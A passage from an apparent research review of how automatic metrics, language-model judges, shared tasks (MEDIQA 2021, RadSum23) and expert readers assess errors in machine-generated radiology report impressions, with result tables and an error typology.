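The radiologists counted clinically significant and insignificant errors separately. *Faithful AI in Medicine* reports that Yu and colleagues found that CheXpert F1 and BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, matched the radiologists' judgements poorly, and that BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were more reliable.

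Yu and colleagues then combined BLEU, BERTScore, the similarity of the CheXbert labels and RadGraph F1 into one score, RadCliQ. They chose the weights by linear regression, fitting the combined score to the radiologists' error counts. RadCliQ predicts the number of errors, so a lower value is better. But the value does not show what the errors are, and it cannot capture information missing from all four component scores.

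GREEN does list the errors. Ostmeier and colleagues gave GPT-4 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and had it count the findings that matched and the errors of each type. They then trained smaller models to reproduce GPT-4's answers, so that hospitals could run the scoring on their own machines. The score is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

The score is 0 if no findings match. For the made-up example report, the impression that omits the pneumothorax has one matched finding and one significant error, so it scores 0.5. The impression with the invented pneumonia has two matched findings and one error, so it scores 0.67. The reworded impression and the one with the extra sentence about edema both score 1, provided the model correctly classifies the changes as unimportant.

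The formula gives every significant error the same weight, and correct findings can offset a dangerous error. An impression with nine matched findings and a missed pneumothorax scores 0.9.

### How closely do the scores agree with radiologists?

Most studies use Kendall's tau to measure agreement between a score and radiologists' judgements. Every pair of generated reports is checked to see whether the score and the radiologists rank the two in the same order. Tau is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are ranked in the same order.

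On ReXVal, Ostmeier and colleagues found a tau of 0.63 for GREEN and 0.61 for RadCliQ. ROUGE-L had a surprisingly high tau of 0.56, close to the 0.57 in their table for RadGraph F1 (their text gives 0.47). When they added up the errors GREEN's model had found instead of using the formula, tau rose to 0.79. The radiologists agreed with each other at 0.81.

This suggests that GREEN ranks reports nearly as well as a radiologist, but its counts for individual reports are much less reliable. It matched the radiologists' number of significant false findings in 34% of reports and their number of missing findings in 38%. Measuring how often a system omits a finding requires accurate counts, which a good ranking does not guarantee.

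ROUGE-L may have done well because of how Yu and colleagues built ReXVal. The candidates are other patients' reports, retrieved from the training data, so some differ from the reference in almost everything and others in very little. Shared words are a fair guide to shared facts when reports differ widely, but a poor one when a single word separates a correct impression from a dangerous one.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, tested that harder case on ReEvalMed, a set of 400 report pairs based on MIMIC-CXR. In half of the pairs, the second report has an error that could affect diagnosis or treatment. In the other half, it has only a harmless change, such as a synonym. For each score, they chose the cut-off that made the worse of its two results as good as possible. In the table, tau comes from Ostmeier and colleagues and the other two columns from Lu and colleagues.

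| Score | Tau on ReXVal | Serious errors flagged | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | 19% | 19% |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 24% | 24% |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| CheXbert labels | not reported | 47% | 49% |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 53.5% | 41.5% |

Random guessing would give about 50% in both columns. BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 fall below that, which means they usually rate the harmless change as worse than the serious error. A serious error in these pairs often changes only a word or two, while harmless rewording can change a whole sentence. The pairs are deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not measure how often the scores fail on ordinary outputs. They do show that a small difference in any of these scores cannot establish that one system is safer than another.

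### Language-model judges

A general-purpose language model can also do the comparison directly. *Towards a clinically accessible radiology foundation model* (2024) used a GPT model to count the six types of error, with separate totals for significant and insignificant ones. The paper also gave the share of reports with no errors, which is easier to relate to patient safety than an average score.

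Lu and colleagues gave eight language models the 400 pairs and had them mark each error as critical, significant or insignificant. Most caught nearly all the serious errors but also flagged harmless changes. GPT-5.1 flagged 98.5% of the serious errors but accepted only 42.5% of the harmless changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best balance, at 91.5% and 84%. Having the models find the differences first and then grade them helped some and hurt others. The share of harmless changes accepted rose to 69.5% for GPT-5.1 and fell to 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge that flags harmless changes will overstate a system's error rate, especially if the system words its impressions differently from the radiologists.

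These tests used chest X-ray reports. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, added RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of scan and 22 parts of the body. Experts had rated each of its generated texts from 0 to 5. The study also used RadEval, a set of chest X-ray reports in which experts had counted the errors.

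Their own method, VERT, has the model give an overall score along with its error counts. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, VERT reached a tau of 0.45 on RaTE-Eval, compared with 0.42 for GREEN's instructions and 0.22 for CRIMSON, a newer method designed for chest X-rays. Adding up the errors gave the best result on RadEval (0.56) but one of the worst on RaTE-Eval (0.20). Agreement with radiologists therefore depends partly on the form of the judge's output, and is higher when the judge and the radiologists both count errors or both give ratings.

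Agreement also varied with the type of imaging. With GPT-4.1, VERT's tau was 0.56 for CT and 0.53 for X-rays, but 0.46 for MRI and 0.36 for CT scans of blood vessels. Each type had only 36 to 84 reports, so the order is uncertain. Training a judge on the task did not make its agreement consistent across datasets. An open model that Bologna and colleagues trained on RaTE-Eval reached 0.58 there, the best result in the study, but only 0.19 on RadEval.

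Testing which errors the judges missed required reports with a known number of errors. GPT-4.1 was told to introduce exactly one, two or three significant errors into a reference report, either all false findings or all missing findings, and to leave everything else unchanged. It then checked that each change was plausible for that scan and body part, with up to five further attempts if it was not. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports found six implausible.

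The judges found most of the false findings, but every method reported too few missing findings when a report had more than one. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, tau between the true and reported numbers was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and about 0.75 for missing ones. One possible reason is that a false finding appears in the text, while the model has to go through the reference and look for each item in turn to notice a missing one.

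On the real outputs in RadEval, most judges counted too many errors when the experts had found fewer than six, and too few when the experts had found more than six. An omission rate from a language-model judge may therefore be too low for the worst reports. The problem may be smaller for short chest X-ray impressions, which have fewer findings to omit.

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured method, in which a language model lists the findings in each report, matches them, and grades every difference. This produces a record that a radiologist can check line by line. On 60 studies, radiologists confirmed 93.6% of the errors the method had counted. Its tau was 0.79 on ReXVal, close to the agreement between radiologists, and 0.52 on an expanded version of RadEval.

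The structure itself did not improve agreement. When Corbière and colleagues gave the same model a single instruction to count the significant errors, it did about as well, scoring 0.81 and 0.56. Newer models also made little difference. On ReXVal, GPT-6 Astra only tied with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that researchers can run on their own machines. The longer procedure mainly helps people see why a report received its score.

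Disagreement among radiologists may limit further progress. For a new test set of CT reports, Corbière and colleagues had a language model insert errors meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists read each report without knowing what had been inserted. They recorded 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them as significant. Their tau with each other was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones. RadMatch's tau with the radiologists was 0.45 for significant errors, about as low as the radiologists' tau with each other. A rate of "clinically significant omissions" therefore depends heavily on who decides what is significant.

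### Checking against the findings

Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that a claim their method counts as unsupported may be a true finding the radiologist left out. In summarisation, a program can determine which is the case by comparing the output directly with the findings section.

Trienes and colleagues used RadNLI to classify the additions that their annotators had marked in 100 MIMIC-CXR reports. RadNLI is a model that predicts whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers compared each added finding or interpretation with every sentence of the findings section, and labelled it as contradicting the source if it contradicted any of those sentences.

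Across four systems, 23% to 29% of the additions contradicted the findings. The findings supported another 32% to 35%, so a comparison with the reference would have penalised the systems for true statements. The findings neither supported nor contradicted the remaining 36% to 45%. These also count as invented if "invented" means unsupported by the source, although some may have had support spread over several sentences, which this method would miss.

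The measured contradiction rate may be too high. RadNLI was right on 77.8% of 480 test pairs, and the sampled reports had nearly six sentences each, so every addition had about six chances of a false alarm. If the model wrongly detected a contradiction in 5% of comparisons, and these mistakes were independent, about 26% of harmless additions would appear to contradict the source, which is as large as the measured rate. Trienes and colleagues present their figures as a first estimate, and the figures are not strong enough to establish how often these systems contradict the findings.

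Omissions are harder to check in this way. RadFact, another method that uses a language model, splits two reports into single statements and tests whether each report supports the statements in the other. Testing an impression's statements against the findings section can identify invented findings. Testing the findings against the impression would count everything the impression leaves out, including "Heart size normal" in the made-up example report, which the radiologist was right to drop. To count only important omissions, a program still needs the reference impression to show which findings matter.

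## What did the public competitions test, and what did they show?

MEDIQA 2021 and RadSum23 were shared tasks, in which every team gets the same reports, scoring and deadline. They compared systems that write impressions from findings. Both included test reports from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and most systems scored much lower on those reports.

### MEDIQA 2021

MEDIQA 2021 had three summarisation tasks, one of them on chest X-ray reports. Teams trained their systems on 91,544 MIMIC-CXR reports and had another 2,000 from MIMIC-CXR and 2,000 from the Indiana collection for validation (Ben Abacha, Mrabet and colleagues, *Overview of the MEDIQA 2021 Shared Task on Summarization*, 2021). The test set had 300 Indiana reports and 300 newly released reports from Stanford. Fourteen teams took part. Each could submit up to ten sets of outputs, and the deadline was a week after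 the release of the test reports (AIcrowd, *MEDIQA 2021*, competition web page, 2021).

The Indiana half was a weak test of transfer. The rules barred teams from training on the rest of either collection, but the organisers let them train on the validation reports, according to *IBMResearch at MEDIQA 2021* (Mahajan, Tsou and Liang, 2021). Teams could therefore learn Indiana's style from 2,000 examples before the test, but they had no Stanford examples to learn from.

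The organisers ranked teams by ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, because it had done well in studies of general summarisation. They also published a score based on CheXbert labels. Mahajan and colleagues describe this as an F1 over seven labels (cardiomegaly, lung opacity, edema, pneumonia, atelectasis, pleural effusion and "no finding"), which do not include pneumothorax.

The table shows the seven teams with accepted papers and the organisers' best baseline. That baseline was the 2018 design by Zhang and colleagues, which has a separate component for the background section.

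| Team | ROUGE-2, full test | ROUGE-2, Indiana | ROUGE-2, Stanford | CheXbert, Indiana | CheXbert, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDKG (Baidu) | 0.436 | 0.596 | 0.277 | 0.705 | 0.655 |
| IBM Research | 0.408 | 0.588 | 0.228 | 0.694 | 0.647 |
| Optum | 0.392 | 0.518 | 0.265 | 0.659 | 0.647 |
| QIAI | 0.378 | 0.504 | 0.252 | 0.497 | 0.551 |
| ChicHealth | 0.324 | 0.378 | 0.269 | 0.587 | 0.629 |
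| damo_nlp | 0.276 | 0.284 | 0.269 | 0.552 | 0.665 |
| *Baseline* | 0.273 | 0.305 | 0.241 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| paht_nlp | 0.199 | 0.148 | 0.249 | 0.615 | 0.683 |

The seven teams finished in the order of their Indiana scores. Those scores ranged from 0.148 to 0.596, while the Stanford scores all fell between 0.228 and 0.277, so the Stanford half had almost no influence on the ranking. The organisers had added the Stanford reports to test how well systems generalise, but the competition mostly measured how well the systems had adapted to the Indiana reports.

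### How the winning system worked

The winning system came from Baidu. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *BDKG at MEDIQA 2021*, built it in four steps:

1. **Pre-trained model.** They started from PEGASUS, a language model with 568 million parameters. Its developers had removed important sentences from documents and trained it to write them back, which is a task close to summarising. The Baidu team trained it further on the Boston reports, with the background section added after the findings.
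2. **Domain adaptation.** For the Indiana half, they continued training on the 2,000 Indiana validation reports and went through them 100 times. For Stanford they had no such reports. They tried training on the Boston reports that most resembled the test reports, but this made the results worse, so they dropped it.
3. **Ensemble.** They trained 16 versions of the model for Indiana and 15 for Stanford, each from a different random start. Every version wrote an impression, and the system kept the one that shared the most words with the others.
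4. **Text normalisation.** For Stanford only, they replaced any negative impression that began with "No acute" with the sentence "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality".

On the validation reports, an ensemble of five versions raised scores by about one or two points out of 100. The ensemble chooses the most typical output, which should remove many errors that only one version makes. But it could also remove a correct finding that only one version mentions, and Dai and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

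The second step made the largest difference. Without it, the system's ROUGE-2 on the Indiana reports was 0.306 instead of 0.596. Its score on the full test would have been 0.292, enough for eighth place.

The fourth step raised ROUGE-2 on the Stanford reports from 0.249 to 0.277 and moved Baidu from sixth to first among the seven teams in the table, although low_rank_AI, which is not in the table, scored slightly higher. The change added no medical information, and the rule could do harm if applied literally, since it would turn "No acute fracture" into a statement about the heart and lungs.

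### Phrasing and facts

The gain from normalisation reflects differences in how radiologists at different hospitals report a normal chest. In the validation reports, Dai and colleagues found that "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" was the whole impression in 14.2% of Indiana reports but only 4.9% of Boston reports. "No acute cardiopulmonary process" accounted for 3.0% in Indiana and 15.0% in Boston. The two sentences mean the same thing but share only two of their three pairs of adjacent words, so a system that writes one when the reference has the other gets a ROUGE-2 of 0.67.

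Such phrases also make it much easier to score well on normal reports. Zhu, He and colleagues (2021), in *paht_nlp @ MEDIQA 2021*, noticed that almost half of the impressions began with words like "No acute" or "No evidence of". They trained one model on the impressions that began with "No" and another on the rest. ROUGE-2 was 0.70 for the first group and 0.37 for the second. The average over all reports therefore doesn't show how much lower the scores are for the second group, which contains most of the abnormal findings.

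IBM's tests show that adapting a model to another hospital's reports can affect its phrasing and factual accuracy differently. Mahajan and colleagues further trained a model built on Boston reports, using 1,800 Indiana reports, and compared the original and adapted models on 200 held-out reports from each hospital.

| | Boston training only | After further training on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2, Indiana | 0.273 | 0.605 |
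| Factual F1, Indiana | 0.638 | 0.678 |
| ROUGE-2, Boston | 0.513 | 0.356 |
| Factual F1, Boston | 0.770 | 0.694 |

On the Indiana reports, ROUGE-2 more than doubled, but factual F1 rose by only four points. The model seems to have learned mostly how Indiana radiologists write. It also got worse on reports from its original hospital, where its factual accuracy fell too. A hospital that adapts a shared system to its own reports can't assume the system still works as well elsewhere.

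IBM tried to avoid this by using separate models for Boston and Indiana and a mixed one for unknown sources. A classifier predicted the source of each test report. When its confidence was at least 70%, the system took the impression from that hospital's model, choosing among several candidates by their predicted observations.

This approach put IBM second overall, but its ROUGE-2 on the Stanford reports was below the baseline (0.228 against 0.241). The classifier had learned from only two hospitals, so it may have sent many Stanford reports to a model tuned to the wrong style. IBM's CheXbert score on the Stanford reports was still above the baseline (0.647 against 0.622), which suggests that the low ROUGE-2 was due more to phrasing than to facts.

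IBM's models had another weakness that did not show in the ranking. They read only the first 128 tokens of their input, so their impressions could not draw on findings near the end of a long report. Baidu's limit was 512 tokens, enough for 99% of the training and validation reports.

The gap between ROUGE-2 and factual scores is clearest for the team paht_nlp. It ranked last by ROUGE-2 among the seven teams in the table, and outside the top ten of all fourteen, but had the best CheXbert score of the seven on the Stanford reports. On the Indiana half, its ROUGE-2 was less than half the baseline's, but its CheXbert score was higher (0.615 against 0.547). Zhu and colleagues describe training on the Boston reports and mention no adaptation to Indiana, so they probably lost points for writing in the Boston style. QIAI had the opposite result, ranking fourth of the seven by ROUGE-2 but having the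 lowest CheXbert score at both hospitals, below the baseline.

ROUGE-2 was of some use as a guide. Baidu also had the best CheXbert score on the full test, and Ben Abacha and colleagues found a correlation of 0.667 between the two measures, which leaves more than half of the variation in CheXbert scores unexplained by ROUGE-2. Ranking by overlap also gives teams a reason to work on phrasing even when accuracy suffers. Before submitting, IBM removed list numbers and blanks from its outputs. This raised ROUGE-2 from 0.400 to 0.408 but lowered the CheXbert score from 0.682 to 0.677, and the official ranking used the version with the higher ROUGE-2.

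The CheXbert scores do not show which system was safest either. They cover few observations, and the organisers did not have radiologists read the outputs. The competition therefore produced no count of omitted or invented findings.

### RadSum23

Delbrouck, Varma and colleagues (2023) ranked teams in the RadSum23 competition by RadGraph F1 instead of ROUGE, noting in *Overview of the RadSum23 Shared Task* that a high ROUGE score does not guarantee a correct summary. The competition received 112 submissions from 11 teams.

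The competition had separate tasks for chest X-rays and for CT and MRI scans. For chest X-rays, teams trained their systems on 125,417 MIMIC-CXR reports. The organisers tested the systems on 1,624 MIMIC-CXR reports and on 1,000 Stanford reports, keeping the radiologists' impressions for the Stanford reports hidden. For CT and MRI, teams trained on 59,320 MIMIC-III reports, with a public test set of 6,526 reports and a hidden one of 6,531.

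Seven teams appear in the results for both X-ray tests. RadSum23 gave its scores out of 100.

| Team | RadGraph F1, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph F1, Stanford | CheXbert F1, MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert F1, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ku-dmis-msra | 50.96 | 43.20 | 76.29 | 72.36 |
| utsa-nlp | 51.84 | 42.86 | 77.93 | 69.41 |
| knowlab | 48.04 | 39.98 | 75.14 | 67.20 |
| shs-nlp | 49.00 | 38.40 | 74.34 | 68.99 |
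| iuteam1 | 39.48 | 27.35 | 58.01 | 40.28 |
| e-health csiro | 44.95 | 23.86 | 71.67 | 53.46 |
| nlpaueb | 36.92 | 23.26 | 59.53 | 50.69 |

The top two teams, utsa-nlp and ku-dmis-msra, scored nearly the same. *UTSA-NLP at RadSum23* (Wang, 2023) describes the utsa-nlp system, which used similar images to find extra text for the model's input. The system led on MIMIC-CXR and scored 0.34 points below ku-dmis-msra on Stanford.

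RadGraph F1 and CheXbert F1 sometimes ranked systems differently here too. On the Stanford data, iuteam1 ranked above e-health csiro although its CheXbert F1 was 13 points lower. Delbrouck and colleagues calculated CheXbert F1 from only five observation categories.

The ku-dmis-msra system received the X-ray images as well as text, so it was not purely a summariser. In *KU-DMIS-MSRA at RadSum23*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) first trained a model to write the findings section from the image, then to write the impression from the image and the findings. On MIMIC-CXR, a single model with images had a CheXbert F1 of 75.7, against 73.6 for a text-only version. RadGraph F1 barely changed (48.2 with images, 47.8 without).

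The images may help a system recover a conclusion that the radiologist left out of the findings. But they make errors harder to trace, since an addition unsupported by the findings may still come from the images.

Kim and colleagues also used an ensemble much like Baidu's, but kept the output with the highest average RadGraph F1 against the others. This raised RadGraph F1 by 2.0 points but CheXbert F1 by only 0.3. Like IBM's clean-up in 2021, the technique targeted the official score and improved it much more than a second measure of quality.

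### From one hospital to another

All seven teams scored lower on the Stanford data than on MIMIC-CXR, with drops in RadGraph F1 ranging from 7.8 points for ku-dmis-msra to 21.1 for e-health csiro. Teams could enter different versions of their systems in different tests, which may partly explain some of these drops. One team, aimi, scored 21.2 on the public CT and MRI test and 35.1 on the hidden one, which is hard to explain if it used the same system for both.

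The X-ray scores fell when the hospital changed, and hiding the reference impressions does not explain the drop. The hidden CT and MRI reports came from the same Boston hospital as the training reports, and every team that took both the open and hidden CT and MRI tests scored higher on the hidden one, aimi by a wide margin and the others slightly.

Differences in phrasing probably explain part of the drop. For ku-dmis-msra, the leading system, ROUGE-L fell by 28% between the two X-ray tests, RadGraph F1 by 15% and CheXbert F1 by only 5%. Scores that depend less on exact wording fell less. This suggests that the system still recognised most of the common observations at Stanford but described them differently from the radiologists there.

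Phrasing can't explain everything, because CheXbert F1 fell by about 18 points between MIMIC-CXR and Stanford for both e-health csiro and iuteam1. Systems that look similar at the hospital they were trained on can differ greatly at a new one. E-health csiro's CheXbert F1 was 4.6 points below ku-dmis-msra's on MIMIC-CXR, but almost 19 points below it at Stanford.

Stanford's reports may also be harder to summarise. The baseline that Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on Stanford reports in 2019 scored well below the one they trained and tested on Rhode Island reports. To separate the effect of harder reports from that of poor transfer, the organisers would have needed to train a system on Stanford reports and test it on the same 1,000. Without that comparison, the 7.8-point drop is best read as the combined effect of both.

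### From one type of scan to another

The results for CT and MRI were lower. The best RadGraph F1 on the hidden test was 36.9, from shs-nlp, whose system Karn (2023) describes in *shs-nlp at RadSum23*. The team further trained Bloomz, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on radiology reports from MIMIC-IV. That database comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III, so the extra text may have included some of the test reports. Even if it didn't, it would have adapted the model to that hospital's style. The team's RadGraph F1 fell by 10.6 points on the Stanford X-rays, the largest drop among the four leading teams.

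The organisers gave one score for all CT and MRI reports together, so it is hard to tell how well a system handled any single type of scan. Head CT makes up 39% of the collection and pelvic MRI only 0.3%, so a system could fail on every pelvic MRI report and its overall score would hardly change.

Chen and colleagues used MIMIC-RRS, the source of the competition's CT and MRI reports, to test transfer between scan types. They trained versions of BART-large on different types of scan and tested each version on all of them. They kept five types out of training: CT of the sinuses and MRI of the spine, neck, abdomen and pelvis. Some of these combined a body part from the training data with a different kind of scan, while the sinuses were a new body part.

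A model trained on head CT reports also did well on head MRI reports, which makes sense because the two describe many of the same structures and diseases. The version trained on every type available for training did best on all the tests, including those on five types it had never seen. Chen and colleagues present these results as a heat map with each column shaded separately. The map shows which training worked best for each type of scan, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a system loses on an unfamiliar type.

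One result from RadSum23 seems at first to show a large benefit from mixing scan types. In *KnowLab at RadSum23*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models on the CT and MRI reports and then on chest X-ray reports. Their best model reached a RadGraph F1 of 48.0 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 29.5 for a baseline trained only on chest X-ray reports.

But that baseline was unusually weak. Its ROUGE-L was 27.7, whereas Chen and colleagues got 46.4 from BART-base trained on chest X-rays alone, and Wu and colleagues got 46.5 after adding CT and MRI reports to the training. The two teams' test reports were nearly or exactly the same, so the extra training seems to have added almost nothing for chest X-rays. Mixing scan types may help mainly with types that have few reports.

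Training on medical research papers did not help either. Chen and colleagues found that BioBART, a version of BART trained on research abstracts, scored slightly lower than ordinary BART on chest X-rays. Zhu and colleagues saw a much larger gap in 2021, when a PEGASUS model trained on research papers scored 0.19 on ROUGE-2 and the general version scored 0.52. Radiology reports are short and full of fragments and set phrases, so they share little with research papers beyond vocabulary. In *Optum at MEDIQA 2021*, Kondadadi, Manchanda and colleagues (2021) found that adding a report's background section to the input improved results on the validation reports but could fail to help in new settings, as their best test result came from the findings alone.

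In 2024 some of the same organisers ran RRG24. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the task, in which systems from eight teams wrote the findings and the impression directly from chest X-ray images. The scores also reflect how well each system read the images, so they cannot show whether summarising had become more accurate since RadSum23.

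## What errors did expert readers find in the summaries?

Between 2018 and 2023, several teams asked radiologists or medical students to read generated impressions. The most detailed study found many omissions and additions, and far fewer errors of location or severity. The systems tested are now old, and newer models seem to produce less unsupported content. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) tested the related task of sorting reports into templates, and doctors in training flagged unsupported content in only 1.0% of X-ray reports.

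### The first comparison with a radiologist

In 2018 Zhang and colleagues trained their system on Stanford X-ray reports covering 12 parts of the body. They then showed one radiologist 100 randomly chosen test reports, each with the original impression and the generated one in random order. The radiologist chose the better impression or called the two roughly equal.

The radiologist rated the system's impression and the human one as equal for 51 reports, preferred the system's for 16 and preferred the human one for 33. The system's output was therefore at least as good in 67% of cases, though with only 100 reports the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 76%. The 67% figure is generous because it includes ties. When the radiologist had a preference, it was for the human version about two times out of three.

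In a separate error analysis, Zhang and colleagues compared 100 model summaries of validation reports with the reference impressions. They judged 63 to be good. Of the rest, 24 lacked critical information, 8 contained something inaccurate or unsupported, 4 were redundant and 6 were ungrammatical. Some summaries had more than one of these problems.

The 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues cites the 2018 study for the claim that about 30% of the outputs had factual errors. This figure probably combines the outputs that lacked critical information with those that had inaccurate or unsupported content. The published counts imply that 27 to 32 outputs had at least one of these faults. Three quarters of the faults were omissions, so the 30% mostly reflects impressions that left out something important rather than ones that stated something false.

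Human readers judged 67% of outputs at least as good as the human version, which is compatible with 30% having factual errors. The remaining 33% were worse, which is close to the share with errors, and the two figures need not match exactly because they come from different reports. The 67% is not an accuracy rate, because an output with an error can still tie with a human impression that has a fault of its own.

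Some summaries that Zhang and colleagues classed as redundant or ungrammatical also contained false statements. One findings section described a badly broken humeral head (the top of the upper arm bone) and a likely fracture of the shoulder blade. The system put both fractures in the shoulder blade. This was their example of redundancy, but it is also an error of location. Their ungrammatical example read "calcification acute bony or joint abnormality". The radiologist had written that there was no such abnormality, so omitting "no" nearly reversed the meaning.

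Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on 2,691 reports from the Indiana collection, without further training, to test whether it would transfer to another organisation. Its ROUGE-L was 34.6, compared with 47.1 on the Stanford test reports. A sentence-copying program scored 14.6 on the Indiana reports. They called the system's Indiana outputs clinically meaningful but gave no expert ratings or error counts for them. In one of the two examples they printed, the system mentioned the after-effects of surgery but left out the emphysema and lung scarring that the radiologist had included in the impression.

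### Ratings of accuracy and completeness

Later studies asked experts to score accuracy and completeness separately. In *Ontology-Aware Clinical Abstractive Summarization* (MacAvaney, Sotudeh and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist scored impressions for 100 reports from a hospital in Washington, DC. The paper's system, which gave extra weight to terms from a radiology dictionary, made critical errors in 5% of cases, compared with 8% for a system without the dictionary. The impressions written by radiologists had no critical errors, but those impressions had already gone through a manual review. The dictionary also improved completeness, which remained a weakness.

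Sotudeh, Goharian and Filice (2020), in *Attend to Medical Ontologies*, tested a similar system on MIMIC-CXR. Two radiologists and a medical student scored 100 generated impressions and their references. About 80% of the generated impressions were at least as good as the references on each measure. The generated impression and its reference both got full marks for accuracy in 71% of cases, but for completeness in only 62%. Sotudeh and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that the choice of findings is subjective or depends on how each institution trains its radiologists.

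For *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology*, Liu, Hyland and colleagues (2023) asked one radiologist to compare GPT-4's impressions with the original ones for 80 reports from the Indiana collection and 40 from MIMIC-CXR.

| Radiologist's verdict | 2018 system, Stanford | GPT-4, Indiana | GPT-4, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the system's impression | 16% | 26.3% | 57.5% |
| Roughly equal | 51% | 43.8% | 10.0% |
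| Preferred the human impression | 33% | 28.8% | 25.0% |
| Ambiguous | not an option | 1.3% | 7.5% |

The share of outputs "at least as good" as the human version is nearly the same in all three columns, at 67% to 70%. But the radiologist in 2018 preferred the human version twice as often as the system's, while the one in 2023 preferred GPT-4's more than twice as often as the human version on MIMIC-CXR. The share doesn't show that difference, or what was wrong with the outputs they judged worse.

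### Eleven types of error

In 2023, Trienes and colleagues studied the errors in generated summaries. They took 100 random reports from the MIMIC-CXR test set and used four systems to generate an impression for each. BertAbs received only the findings. GSum also received sentences selected from the findings, while WGSum and WGSum+CL received the findings and a network of the clinical terms in the findings.

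Six fifth-year medical students read the outputs. Three students checked each one, producing 1,200 sets of annotations, and a majority vote decided which errors counted. They compared each output with the reference impression rather than the findings, and highlighted words that differed in meaning. The work took 23 hours in total, or just over a minute per output for each reader.

The table gives a simplified example of each type of error, mostly from the students' instructions. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest figure among the four systems.

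| Error | Reference impression | Generated impression | Share of outputs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding omitted | New left lung opacity and effusion. | New left lung opacity. | 43–52% | 0.64 |
| Change over time omitted | Effusions have nearly resolved. | No acute process. | 15–19% | 0.34 |
| Earlier exam not mentioned | Edema has increased since Monday's exam. | Edema has increased. | 1–3% | 0.23 |
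| Advice or communication omitted | No pneumothorax. Repeat X-ray today. | No pneumothorax. | 16–19% | 0.83 |
| Finding added | Opacity, perhaps consolidation. | Opacity, perhaps atelectasis or consolidation. | 44–57% | 0.66 |
| Comparison over time added | Edema. | Edema. Stable cardiomegaly. | 6–9% | 0.44 |
| Mention of earlier exam added | Edema has increased. | Edema has increased since Monday's exam. | 0–1% | 0.08 |
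| Advice or communication added | Right effusion. | Right effusion. Doctor paged at 4:45 p.m. | 3–8% | 0.65 |
| Contradictory finding added | Right effusion unchanged. | New right effusion. | 0–3% | 0.26 |
| Wrong location | New left lung opacity. | New right lung opacity. | 5–8% | 0.26 |
| Wrong severity | Effusion has nearly resolved. | Effusion has resolved. | 6–9% | 0.41 |

An opacity is a pale patch on the image. Only 14% to 22% of the outputs had no errors at all.

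These counts measure difference from the radiologist's impression, not danger, because the students did not grade how much each error mattered. One stock phrase could count as several errors. If the reference was "Left basilar opacity is resolved. COPD" (a chronic lung disease) and the system wrote "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", the instructions required students to mark an omitted finding, an omitted change and an added finding.

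Many added findings are probably harmless. In the CT reports that Corbière and colleagues deliberately altered, radiologists rated 71% of the invented findings as clinically insignificant.

Some of the rarer errors are more worrying. In one case, the reference described air and fluid around the right lung as unchanged. WGSum's summary described them as new and added that the referring physician "was paged at 4:45 p.m." Trienes and colleagues think additions of this kind probably have no basis in the report. If nobody sent that page, the record would falsely show that a doctor had received an urgent warning.

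The agreement figures use two scales that are not directly comparable. For errors that students highlighted in the text, the figure is an F1 between annotators. For location and severity, it is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The alphas of 0.26 and 0.41 are low, so the rates for wrong location and wrong severity are less certain than those for omitted findings.

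The students could also describe errors outside the 11 types, and did so for 21% to 29% of outputs. Most of these comments were about imprecise wording, such as "right pleural effusion" for an effusion the radiologist had described as split into several pockets. In nine cases, the wording of the output expressed either more or less certainty than the reference.

BertAbs omitted findings most often (52%) and added them least often (44%). GSum omitted them least often (43%) and added them most often (57%). Giving a system hints about what to include may therefore reduce omissions but increase additions, although differences of this size are uncertain with only 100 reports.

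### Do the additions contradict anything?

Expert readers saw added findings that contradicted the reference in at most 3% of outputs, but the automatic check described earlier, which used the RadNLI model, classified 23% to 29% of added findings as contradicting the source.

The invented report from the first section shows how both can be true. Its findings include "No pulmonary edema", but its reference impression mentions only the pneumothorax and the effusions. If a system adds "Pulmonary edema", a program that compares the output with the findings detects a contradiction, but a student who compares it with the reference sees only an extra finding. A short reference mentions few subjects, so there is little in it to contradict.

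The percentages also have different bases, since the students' is a share of outputs and the automatic check's is a share of added findings. Per 100 outputs, the automatic check found very roughly 10 to 20 contradictions, still far more than the students did.

The students' figure may be too low even as a measure of conflict with the reference. They marked contradictory findings 34 times, but a majority agreed on only five contradictions. Some conflicts were also recorded under other categories. A finding on the wrong side counted as a wrong location, and the free-text comments included 29 cases in which the output replaced a finding with an incorrect one.

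The automatic figure could be too high or too low. Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, used simple rules to build RadNLI's radiology training pairs. Their only rule for contradictions required one of the two sentences to be negated, as in "small bilateral pleural effusions" and "No pleural effusions". They labelled pairs that differed in side, such as a left and a right effusion, as neutral. RadNLI may therefore miss additions that name the wrong side.

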